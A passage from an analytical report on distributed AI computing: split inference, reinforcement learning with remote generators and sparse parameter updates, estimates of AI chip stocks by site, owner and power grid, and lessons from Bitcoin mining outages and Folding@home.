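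The machines can produce far more tokens per second in total than any one user receives. If each of the ten machines needs 5 milliseconds of computing per token, one trip takes 550 milliseconds and each machine is idle 99% of the time. By handling about 110 conversations at once, the machines could produce 200 tokens per second in total, though each user would still get fewer than two. This suits work in which nobody is waiting for a particular answer, such as generating training data. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project split models between machines for that purpose, according to Epoch AI.

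A split copy is also easier to interrupt than a whole one, because it needs every machine in the group. When a machine drops out, its part of the working memory is lost, so a replacement needs both the missing layers and a way to rebuild that memory. A power cut at any of the ten locations would stop the copy unless machines elsewhere held the same layers. Eight Sparks in one room can run the 753-billion-parameter GLM 5.3 at 31 tokens per second, so people who can afford them have little reason to split a model between cities.

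### Reinforcement learning with distant generators

Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. Copies of the model attempt tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and software scores the attempts. A trainer then changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and sends the new parameters to the copies. According to SemiAnalysis, most open-weight models use some variant of a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely.

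Generating the attempts takes most of the machine time, because a copy of the model writes one token at a time, while the trainer can process the finished text in one pass. The trainer does about three times as much arithmetic per token, because it adds a backward pass that takes twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI explains that generation still needs more chip-hours because the chips spend so much time waiting for data from memory. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe separate clusters for the two jobs as the emerging standard.

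Many attempts are also useless for training. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average, so the trainer can't use them to improve the model. The copies then have to generate more.

Prime Intellect ran the biggest public test with volunteers' machines, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). A central cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model while the volunteers' machines generated 4,096 attempts per round, 16 for each of 256 problems. Over 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. The generating machines did 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

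Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so Prime Intellect had to check the work. Each machine sent a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its text. A validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the values. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. It caught machines that used a smaller or more heavily quantized model to save money.

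Jaghouar and colleagues write that consumer graphics cards can do the generating. But the machines ran the model at 16 bits per parameter, and at that precision it takes up 62 GB, which would almost fill two RTX 5090 cards before counting working memory.

The finished model was only slightly better at math and programming than QwQ-32B, the model the run started from, and slightly worse at following instructions. It scored 78.8 to QwQ-32B's 76.6 on one math competition, 64.9 to 64.8 on the next year's, and 67.8 to 66.1 on a programming test. QwQ-32B had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is therefore better evidence that the training system works than that it produces much better models.

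### Why slightly outdated copies are good enough

The copies keep working with an older version of the parameters while the newest one is on its way, because waiting for it over slow links would leave most of the machines idle. A correct solution from a slightly older model is still a useful example of what works. The attempts become less useful as the gap between versions grows, because more of them are ones the current model would no longer make.

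INTELLECT-2 used parameters that were two steps old. In the main run, sending the parameters took 14 minutes on average and collecting enough checked attempts took another 29, for a total of 43 minutes. The trainer needed about 21 minutes per round, so with a lag of two rounds, the next batch was ready almost exactly when the trainer finished the last one.

Studies disagree about how much lag is safe. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its scores during training matched those of a run without lag. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and then tested it on new problems. Given 16 tries at each competition math problem, it solved 73% after training with a lag of one step, 67% with two and 63% with four. On an easier test, the scores were 90.4%, 88.8% and 89.0%.

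The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop from 73% to 63% amounts to about three of them. But both tests point in the same direction, and scores on new problems matter more than scores during training. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) also notes that some other training methods tolerate little lag, including distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Keeping the lag to a step or two seems sensible, and that requires delivering the parameters quickly.

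### Sending only the numbers that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent the whole model every time. The trainer split it into pieces and sent them to relay servers, and the contributors' machines started downloading before the last piece had reached the relays. Each machine chose among the relays by their recent speed and reliability. Sending 62 GB took 14 minutes, an average of about 590 Mbit/s. In ECHO-2, a later system, the generating machines pass the parameters to each other, but *Train High, Ship Low* points out that each of them still receives the full model.

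Several systems from 2026 send much less, because very few of the stored numbers change from one step to the next. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The trainer stores each parameter precisely, but the copies use a version rounded to 16 bits. Near 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a parameter by around 0.000003, so a parameter halfway between two rounding boundaries would need over a thousand steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

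The measurements agree with this explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same at each step, according to Jiang. Ruan and colleagues found that about 1% of values changed in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model under three training methods, and up to 2.6% in other models. The explanation assumes that training uses Adam, the usual optimizer, and Jiang considers it an open question whether the same holds for Muon.

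Ruan and colleagues' system, AuroraRL, works as follows:

1. The trainer compares the new rounded parameters with the previous ones and lists the values that changed.
2. It records each position as the distance from the previous change. If 1% of the values change, the average distance is 100, and any distance below 128 fits into a single byte.
3. It sends the list in pieces over several connections at once, while the copies continue with the old version.
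4. One machine in each region receives the list and passes it to the others there, so it crosses the long link only once.
5. Each copy applies the changes between two batches of work. The result is identical to a full download.

| System | Parameters | Full model | Sent per update | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 62 GB | 62 GB | 14 minutes on average |
| AuroraRL | 8 billion | 15.6 GB | 0.2 GB | 3 seconds, US to Canada |
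| Fireworks AI's example | – | 1,100 GB | 22 GB | a few minutes, worldwide |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | – | a few GB | – |

With the trainer in the United States and the copies in Canada, five steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the trainer sent the full model. AuroraRL was 1 to 9% slower than the speed Ruan and colleagues calculated for a single data center with very fast links. Spreading four generating machines across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, instead of placing them all in Canada, reduced the speed by 14%.

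The scattered chips were also cheaper to rent. With the 8-billion-parameter model, they processed 21% more tokens per dollar than a single cluster, and with a 14-billion-parameter model, 59% more. The second figure is high partly because fast clusters come in blocks of eight chips, so the cluster's chip count had to be rounded up.

These models were small, but Cursor, which makes coding software, has used the same approach for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The processors ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers in which the model practiced programming. After each step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model to shared cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them independently.

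*Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* is by Fireworks AI, which ran the generating side for Cursor. The updates in its example are larger than those Cursor reports, perhaps because Cursor's copies used fewer bits per parameter, and coarser rounding hides more of the changes. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for another coding model.

Composer 2 improved on its starting model much more than INTELLECT-2 did. It scored 61% on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 36% for Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model it started from, and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Part of the gain came from additional pre-training before the reinforcement learning that used distant generators. Still, by March 2026 Cursor had used distant generators to make a commercial model that was competitive in its field.

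### Losing a generating site and losing the trainer

Reinforcement learning tolerates the loss of a generating site well. Like the coordinator in the SURF and Oak Ridge run, AuroraRL gives each machine a limited time to finish its work, set at two to three times as long as a task usually takes. If the machine doesn't finish, AuroraRL gives the work to another. Meanwhile, the trainer continues with the attempts that arrive. In a test by Ruan and colleagues on four rented machines, the cloud provider took one back. Output fell briefly from about 13,400 to 4,700 tokens per second, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with three machines. It returned to 13,500 after a replacement joined eight steps later.

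A machine that returns after an outage can download the updates it missed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 77 updates are together as large as the full model. At roughly a minute per step, downloading the whole model is quicker than downloading the missed updates if the outage lasts longer than about 80 minutes.

Losing one machine of four is a much milder test than losing a region, but Cursor's experience supports the same conclusion. During the Composer 2 run, the training job didn't fail even though the services that generated attempts and ran the virtual computers had many partial or full outages.

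The trainer's chips need very fast links, so Jiang recommends keeping them in one cluster and moving only the generation elsewhere. Cursor ran the backward pass only on its training cluster, with spare machines ready to replace broken ones. A power cut to the whole cluster would stop the spares too.

INTELLECT-2 also relied on central relays, validators and a program that assigned the work, all run by Prime Intellect. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that some of these were potential single points of failure. The contributors' machines checked a central counter to find which round still needed attempts. If the trainer had lost power, they could have filled the batches already open, but then would have had no useful work. The trainer did about a fifth of the computing, but losing it would have stopped all the learning.

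Each generating site would still have a recent copy of the model and could keep answering questions with it. But that copy contains only the rounded parameters. The trainer holds the optimizer's running averages and the precise parameter values, including small changes that haven't yet shown up in the rounded version. To continue training properly at another site, the operators would need a checkpoint stored there, about 16,000 GB for a trillion-parameter model, and a second cluster with links fast enough for training.

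Spreading the trainer itself would require a method such as DiLoCo. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest training several models separately with reinforcement learning and merging them during the run, but did not test this. Ruan and colleagues also leave combining a dispersed trainer with dispersed generators to future work.

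## Counts of AI chips, sites and the grids that feed them

How much computing a power cut would stop depends on where the chips are and how much each site relies on the others. At the end of 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents are probably in operation worldwide. The largest known site has about 1.5 million of them, a little under 4%. Most of the computing capacity at the large sites researchers have located is on one synchronous grid, the Eastern Interconnection.

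### The world's stock of AI chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, with less than 2% of it at the largest site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later distinguished chips sold from chips in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, only the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million, were running at the end of December. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running.

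Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. By the same reasoning, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of 2026 with a three-month delay, or about 31 million with a six-month delay.

Quarterly sales give a similar total. Buyers bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, the next three quarters would add about 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million, which would bring the total sold by the end of September 2026 to 39 million. Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's sales data, so any error in it would affect both.

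The largest site's share of the world's AI computing power seems to have doubled since December 2025, but part of that increase comes from a revised estimate. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and later that it had around 500,000 at the end of 2025. The higher figure is about 3% of the computing power running worldwide at that time. The record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months, while the world's stock is now doubling about every nine. If both trends continue, the largest site's share will grow by about a quarter per year.

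### How researchers count chips and sites

Epoch AI's world total comes from sales. It estimates the number of chips from the makers' revenue, typical prices, company statements and analysts' reports, and then converts them:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The conversion matters because chips are improving quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled.

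Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. The count covers five large chip designers and leaves out smaller ones. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, though this makes little difference because companies bought most of the stock in the last two years. Sales figures don't show where the chips went, which is a bigger limitation for judging the effect of a power cut.

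Epoch AI keeps a list of large data centers, which it finds through news, company announcements and satellite images before looking for permits and other documents. If it knows how many chips a site has and of what type, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise it infers the power from the cooling equipment visible from above, which is less reliable. The estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so if it is 1,246 megawatts (MW), the true value could easily be anywhere from 890 to 1,740 MW.

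The list mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and should reach at least 100 MW when complete, though Epoch AI uses a lower threshold outside the United States. It omits most older data centers with AI chips. It also omits most small ones, which can have a large combined capacity.

Changes in the list don't show how fast companies are building. In July it had just over 60 sites, some still under construction, and covered about 27% of the world's AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September it had 86 sites and covered 44% (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Companies couldn't have built that much in two months, so most of the increase must come from adding sites to the list.

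By November the list had 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. At the five largest, each gigawatt supports about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the same ratio holds at the others, the 99 sites have about 17 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of a world stock of 40 million. More than half of the world's AI computing power would then be at sites that aren't on the list.

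### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 thought only around a dozen companies owned enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they combined several sites.

The companies that develop the best-known models often rent their chips. The table shows the chips five of these companies used in December 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

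| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

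Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million of the 16 million AI chips then running, or 38%. Other companies used the rest for their own language models, for open-weight models, and for tasks such as recommending posts and advertisements. Stopping these five developers would therefore have left most of the world's AI chips running, though not the most capable models.

A single site matters much more to one developer than to the world. Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle at the end of 2025, about 40% of the computing power it used. SpaceXAI had about 90% of its computing power at its two Colossus sites in Memphis.

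Renting can spread that risk. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That makes Anthropic less dependent on New Carlisle, Indiana, but New Carlisle and the Colossus sites in Memphis are on the same synchronous grid.

### Countries

Since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share was 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are slower models.

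These estimates use customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a finished piece of silicon into a usable part, so the records show which countries they go to next. This is better evidence of location than ownership is, because US companies also build data centers abroad. But the records identify only the country, not the site or grid.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips, so its total for Chinese companies is probably too low.

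China's sites also seem smaller. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

### The largest sites and their grids

The table shows the five sites that can draw the most power, as listed by Epoch AI in November 2026. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. A ranking from November 6 still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The last column assumes a world stock of 40 million.

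| Site | Synchronous grid | IT power | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Eastern | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 3.7% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Eastern | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 2.0% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Texas | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 2.5% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Eastern | 676 MW | 0.77 million | 1.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Eastern | 636 MW | 0.77 million | 1.9% |

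These five have about 12% of the world's AI computing power and 28% of the IT power on the list. The Eastern Interconnection covers four of them, which have 81% of the five's combined IT power.

Epoch AI doesn't sort the other 94 sites by grid, but it does name the states with the most sites. That is enough for a rough estimate:

1. The four largest eastern sites account for 3.6 GW of IT power.
2. The 94 sites outside the top five average 120 MW each.
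3. Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa have 22 sites between them, including Prometheus. At the average size, the other 21 add 2.5 GW. The Eastern Interconnection therefore has at least about 6.1 GW, or 39% of the total.
4. Texas has 15 sites, including Abilene, with about 2.5 GW. Most of the state is on the Texas grid, though some edges belong to the other two.
5. The remaining 59 sites, in other states and abroad, have about 7.1 GW. If a third of that is on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid's share of the total is 54%. If two-thirds is, its share is 69%.

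The eastern grid has about 60% of the computing power at the known sites, as a reasonable middle estimate. Its share of the world's total is probably lower, because the list contains mostly US sites. If the eastern grid has around 70% of US computing power, and the United States has 72% of the world's, the eastern grid has about half of the world's total.

The five sites that Epoch AI expects to be largest when complete, all by 2028, are Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, New Carlisle, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, and Colossus 2. Each would have 1.5 to 2.3 GW of IT power. Only the New Mexico site is outside the Eastern Interconnection's area, so that grid's share of the top five would again be 81%.

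A site in a grid's area doesn't necessarily get all its power from that grid. Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators that can produce 1.7 GW, according to Lorica, although nobody has disclosed where they will be. These generators could supply about 8% of the 20.4 GW that the 99 sites on the list could draw, including cooling. The estimates by grid are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a grid collapse would stop.

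### Smaller data centers

Lorica discusses a proposal to build forty 25 MW sites instead of one 1 GW campus, so that companies could use spare capacity on local grids rather than wait for new power lines. Each site would hold about 21,000 H100-equivalents at 1.2 kW each, and it would take around 1,900 such sites to hold the world's whole stock.

Data centers of this size already exist. The July 2024 disturbance knocked out about 60 data center loads of 2 to 85 MW, although most of them probably ran ordinary software rather than AI. Epoch AI's list includes some AI sites under 50 MW, and Cloudflare runs models close to users in many cities. But the forty-site network is still a proposal, and small sites have so far supplemented the giant campuses without replacing any.

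Telecom buildings and utility substations could host even smaller groups of chips, since they already have power and often fiber. Such sites are far below the threshold for Epoch AI's list, so it doesn't show how many are operating. These sites could run complete copies of a model, but a few racks in each building would add little to the total. A thousand sites of 1 MW would have about 830,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has.

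The spare capacity may not be available when a site needs it. In a simulation for San Francisco, two AI sites with a combined demand of 11 MW overloaded a transformer. In a simulation near Houston, the grid had room for a 25 MW site at night but almost none on summer afternoons. These results suggest that a region can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver a few megawatts to a particular location.

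One way around this is to use less power when the grid is busy. California's grid operator is proposing faster connections for customers that agree to do so. Lorica suspects that batteries will often be more practical than pausing expensive chips.

Splitting a project into small pieces doesn't always avoid the rules for big ones. In one analysis of 55 utility pricing plans, half set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one once their total demand reaches 50 MW. Developers who wanted separate treatment would have to put the sites further apart, which would also make them less likely to lose power together.

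The effect on other customers' electricity rates depends on the same spare capacity. In another study, a new 500 MW customer lowered those rates by about 6% where the grid had room, because more users shared its fixed costs, and raised them by about 3% where the utility had to build more. Small sites may also need backup generators, which bring noise and require air permits, and spreading the work over forty sites would affect neighbors at each one. Texas has the most sites on Epoch AI's list, and its incoming governor has promised to pause approvals of new data centers.

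Satellites have added almost nothing to the world's computing capacity so far. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. Twelve satellites that China launched in May 2025 can together perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as two or three H100s.

### Graphics cards, PCs and phones

Consumer devices are much harder to count in H100-equivalents because their owners keep them for very different lengths of time and the slowest are hundreds of times slower than the fastest. The table uses round assumptions instead of sales records, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

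| Devices | Number in use (assumed) | Average speed compared with an H100 (assumed) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 200 million | 6% | 12 million |
| PCs without such a card | 1.3 billion | 0.2% | 2.6 million |
| Phones | 4 billion | 0.25% | 10 million |

That makes about 25 million H100-equivalents in theory, more than half the total for all AI chips in data centers, but people could use only a small part of it for capable models.

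Most of the devices have too little memory to run a model like Qwen3.8 27B on their own. Its 4-bit version takes up about 17 GB before any working memory, and a typical gaming card has 8 to 12 GB. If 3% of gaming cards have at least 24 GB, and each is a third as fast as an H100, those 6 million cards equal 2 million H100s, a twelfth of the paper total. The other devices could still run smaller models, or share a larger one over slow links.

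Even a device with enough memory can't use much of its rated speed. A home computer serving one user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, and a phone soon drains its battery.

The owners also have to take part. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest project of this kind so far. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Epoch AI. That equals about 1,200 H100s at their 8-bit speed, but this comparison understates the project's capacity because protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, which an H100 processes much more slowly. At 32 bits, the volunteers' machines matched about 36,000 H100s, still less than 0.2% of the consumer total in the table.

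Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is similar in scale to the runs for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but was already too small for a frontier model in December 2025. The calculation assumes the machines could train a model at that speed, which is unlikely given their memory and connections.

Consumer devices are much more spread out than data centers. About 3% of the world's people live in the area the Eastern Interconnection serves. Even if they own twice as many devices per person as the world average, a collapse of that grid would reach about 6% of the world's consumer devices, compared with about half of the AI chips in data centers.

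## How other dispersed computing networks responded to shocks

Nobody has measured what a large power cut does to a dispersed AI network. The nearest evidence comes from Bitcoin mining, which has several times lost much of its computing power in a region or country, and from Folding@home, whose volunteers joined in huge numbers in 2020 and then mostly left.

Bitcoin is a digital currency, and mining is the work of adding new payments to its shared record. Miners' machines compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the first miner to solve it earns new bitcoins and fees. The network's hashrate is its total guessing speed, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is 10^18 guesses. Researchers estimate the hashrate from the puzzle's difficulty and the time between solutions. Roughly every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a solution again takes ten minutes on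 average.

### A week-long blackout in Xinjiang

In April 2021 a flood trapped 21 people in a coal mine in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. The local government ordered safety inspections, which temporarily shut several power plants. Scharnowski and Shi (2026) used the power shortage as a natural experiment in *Bitcoin blackout*. Bitcoin's hashrate fell 24%, from about 170 to 130 EH/s, and returned to its earlier level after about a week, as the power came back. They estimate that the lost machines had drawn about 2,000 MW. The computing equipment at the two largest AI sites on Epoch AI's list can draw slightly more than that.

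Xinjiang had about 25% of the world's mining at the time, so the network lost almost exactly the region's share. Miners elsewhere didn't fill the gap, presumably because their machines were already running at full speed. Solutions took about 30% longer, fees rose, and the network processed fewer payments.

Cheap coal power had attracted cryptocurrency miners to the same area, so a quarter of a worldwide network depended on a few power plants even though the machines had many owners.

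### China's ban

Two months later, China's government banned mining altogether. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the hashrate fell 38% in June 2021 and then rose 20% over July and August. That left it at about three-quarters of its earlier level (0.62 × 1.20 = 0.74). *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives a low of 57 EH/s on June 27 and an almost full recovery, to 194 EH/s, by December 21, about six months later. In February 2022 the hashrate reached a record 248 EH/s.

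The low of 57 EH/s is two-thirds below April's 170, but it is an estimate for a single day. At a third of its normal speed, the network solves only about 50 puzzles a day, so chance alone can easily move the estimate by 14%. The true low was probably between the two figures.

Miners outside China had a strong reason to add machines. Bitcoin pays out about the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. After 38% of the guesses disappeared and the difficulty adjusted, each remaining guess earned about 1.6 times as many coins.

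Chinese miners were also used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes a yearly migration from Xinjiang to Sichuan, where the rainy season brings cheap hydropower. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over the season. AI hardware would be much harder to move, because a mining machine of the time drew about 2 kW, while each rack in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would need almost 200 kW, including its share of the cooling.

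### Where mining went, and how much stayed in China

The table shows each country's share of the world's hashrate. The first three columns use Cambridge's data, and the last uses Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The totals for August and January follow from the US figures.

| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
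| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| World total | about 170 EH/s (before the blackout) | 121 EH/s | 188 EH/s | 940 EH/s |

The US share doubled by August partly because the total had shrunk. But US mining also grew, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 in January.

China's reported hashrate of zero in August is almost certainly wrong. The figure jumped to 30 EH/s in September, and the Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. They think many miners had kept working in China and used foreign proxy servers, which made their machines appear to be in other countries. The August data put 9% of the world's mining, or about 11 EH/s, in Ireland and Germany, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either. If all of that mining was really in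 China, it would account for just over a third of what reappeared there in September.

Between August and January, the network gained about 67 EH/s. The recorded increase was 28 EH/s in the United States and 40 EH/s in China, but some of China's 40 had probably been running all along. It is therefore hard to say how much of the recovery came from machines that moved abroad.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges other weaknesses in its map. The map relies on the internet addresses of miners at three or four mining pools, groups of miners that work together and share the rewards. These pools cover only 32–38% of the network, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China. The map also ends in January 2022. The world total doesn't depend on location, so the size of the fall and the speed of the recovery are much better established than where the machines went.

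Later evidence supports the conclusion that a lot of mining continued in China. GulfBase (2025) reports that the country's share was back to 14% by October 2025, and that sales there by the mining machine maker Canaan were rebounding. Philpot's figure of 115 EH/s for June 2026 is higher than China's total before the ban, which was about 78 EH/s (46% of 170 EH/s). But newer machines make more guesses per watt, so China may well have fewer machines than before.

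### Kazakhstan loses its internet connection

On January 5, 2022, amid widespread protests, Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet. Within a few hours, 12% of Bitcoin's computing power had disappeared, according to data that Fortune (2022) quotes from Larry Cermak of the news site The Block. The Block's *Bitcoin mining pool hashrates fall amid Kazakhstan internet shutdown* (2022) reports that computing power fell by 11.6% at AntPool, 12.8% at F2Pool and 19.2% at ViaBTC, all large mining pools.

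Kazakhstan's miners lost their internet connection rather than their electricity, although power outages had also interrupted mining there in late 2021. A machine can keep guessing offline, but a solution earns nothing unless it reaches the rest of the network in time. TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet* quotes a researcher who said that, in practice, all the machines in the country should be off.

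Kazakhstan had about 13% of the world's mining that month, so a 12% fall means most of its miners dropped out. Some may have stayed online, since ForkLog (2022) reports that a few wired and mobile providers kept working. Cambridge says the shutdown lasted a week. The whole network reached a record 248 EH/s the following month.

### Machines that stop although they could run

In January 2026 a winter storm hit about three dozen US states. FXStreet's *Bitcoin hashrate briefly drops to mid-2025 levels amid US winter storm* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's hashrate fell by more than 40% in two days, to 663 EH/s, and was back at 854 EH/s by Monday. Chance variation in such short-term figures probably exaggerated the fall, because the United States had only about 38% of the world's mining in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025).

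Many of the machines that stopped still had electricity. Gizmodo (2026) reports that users of Luxor, a large mining pool, cut their power use by about half because electricity prices had surged, and that some made money by selling power back to the grid. Miners also leave when Bitcoin loses value. Philpot attributes most of a 12% fall in hashrate between December 2025 and June 2026 to a Bitcoin price about 50% below its peak. This drop in hashrate is as large as the one during Kazakhstan's shutdown and has lasted much longer.

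Recovery isn't guaranteed. After US and Israeli strikes on Iran's military and energy infrastructure in February 2026, the country's Bitcoin hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s, and it was still near that level months later. Philpot expects any recovery to depend on repairs to the grid. The rest of the network was barely affected, because Iran had less than 1% of total hashrate.

### Folding@home in 2020

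Folding@home splits protein simulations into small pieces and sends them to volunteers' computers. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months when it turned to the COVID-19 virus in early 2020. The central part of the project couldn't keep up. Inter Press Service reports that so many people joined in March that the project ran out of simulations to give them, and the incoming results overloaded its servers.

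The project's speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculated that 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at that speed would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a fifth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The peak figure may be too high. Zimmerman and colleagues estimate it at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would give only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. They counted devices that took part during a three-day window and deliberately assumed slow hardware. According to Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, the project's public figure counted every device that had returned work in the past 50 days, so it included machines whose owners had already stopped taking part.

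The great majority of the volunteers clearly left, although the counts from before and after may not use the same definition. Inter Press Service's figures imply around 700,000 volunteers in 2020. *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread on the project's forum, puts the number of active users since the pandemic at mostly 8,000 to 12,000, and a user needs to complete only one piece of work a week to count as active. In another thread, *Over 2 exaflops!*, users noted that the project's speed had dropped to 1.99 × 10^18 operations per second, 18% below the peak.

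### How closely AI work resembles mining

Mining is unusually easy to interrupt. Wrong guesses bring a machine no closer to a solution, so a machine that stops for an hour loses only an hour of guessing. The table compares mining with other kinds of dispersed work.

| Work | Contact with other machines | Lost when a machine stops | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Short messages | Only the time it is off | None |
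| Folding@home | At the start and end of each piece of work | At most the current piece | None |
| Complete copies of a model | None between copies | Answers in progress | More requests each |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | New parameters every step or two | Attempts in progress | None while the trainer runs |
| Training with rare synchronization | Every few dozen or few hundred steps | Work since the last exchange | None if the software can continue without it |
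| Ordinary synchronized training | Every step | The whole run's work since the last checkpoint | All wait |

Running a complete copy of a model at each site is the arrangement most like Bitcoin mining. A regional power cut should stop roughly that region's share of the copies, as it did with miners in Xinjiang, and leave the rest running. An AI company with spare chips elsewhere could make up some of the loss, which miners already running at full speed couldn't do. The company could also switch to a smaller model that serves more people per chip, so service could recover before the lost hardware came back, much as Bitcoin's does when its software makes the puzzle easier.

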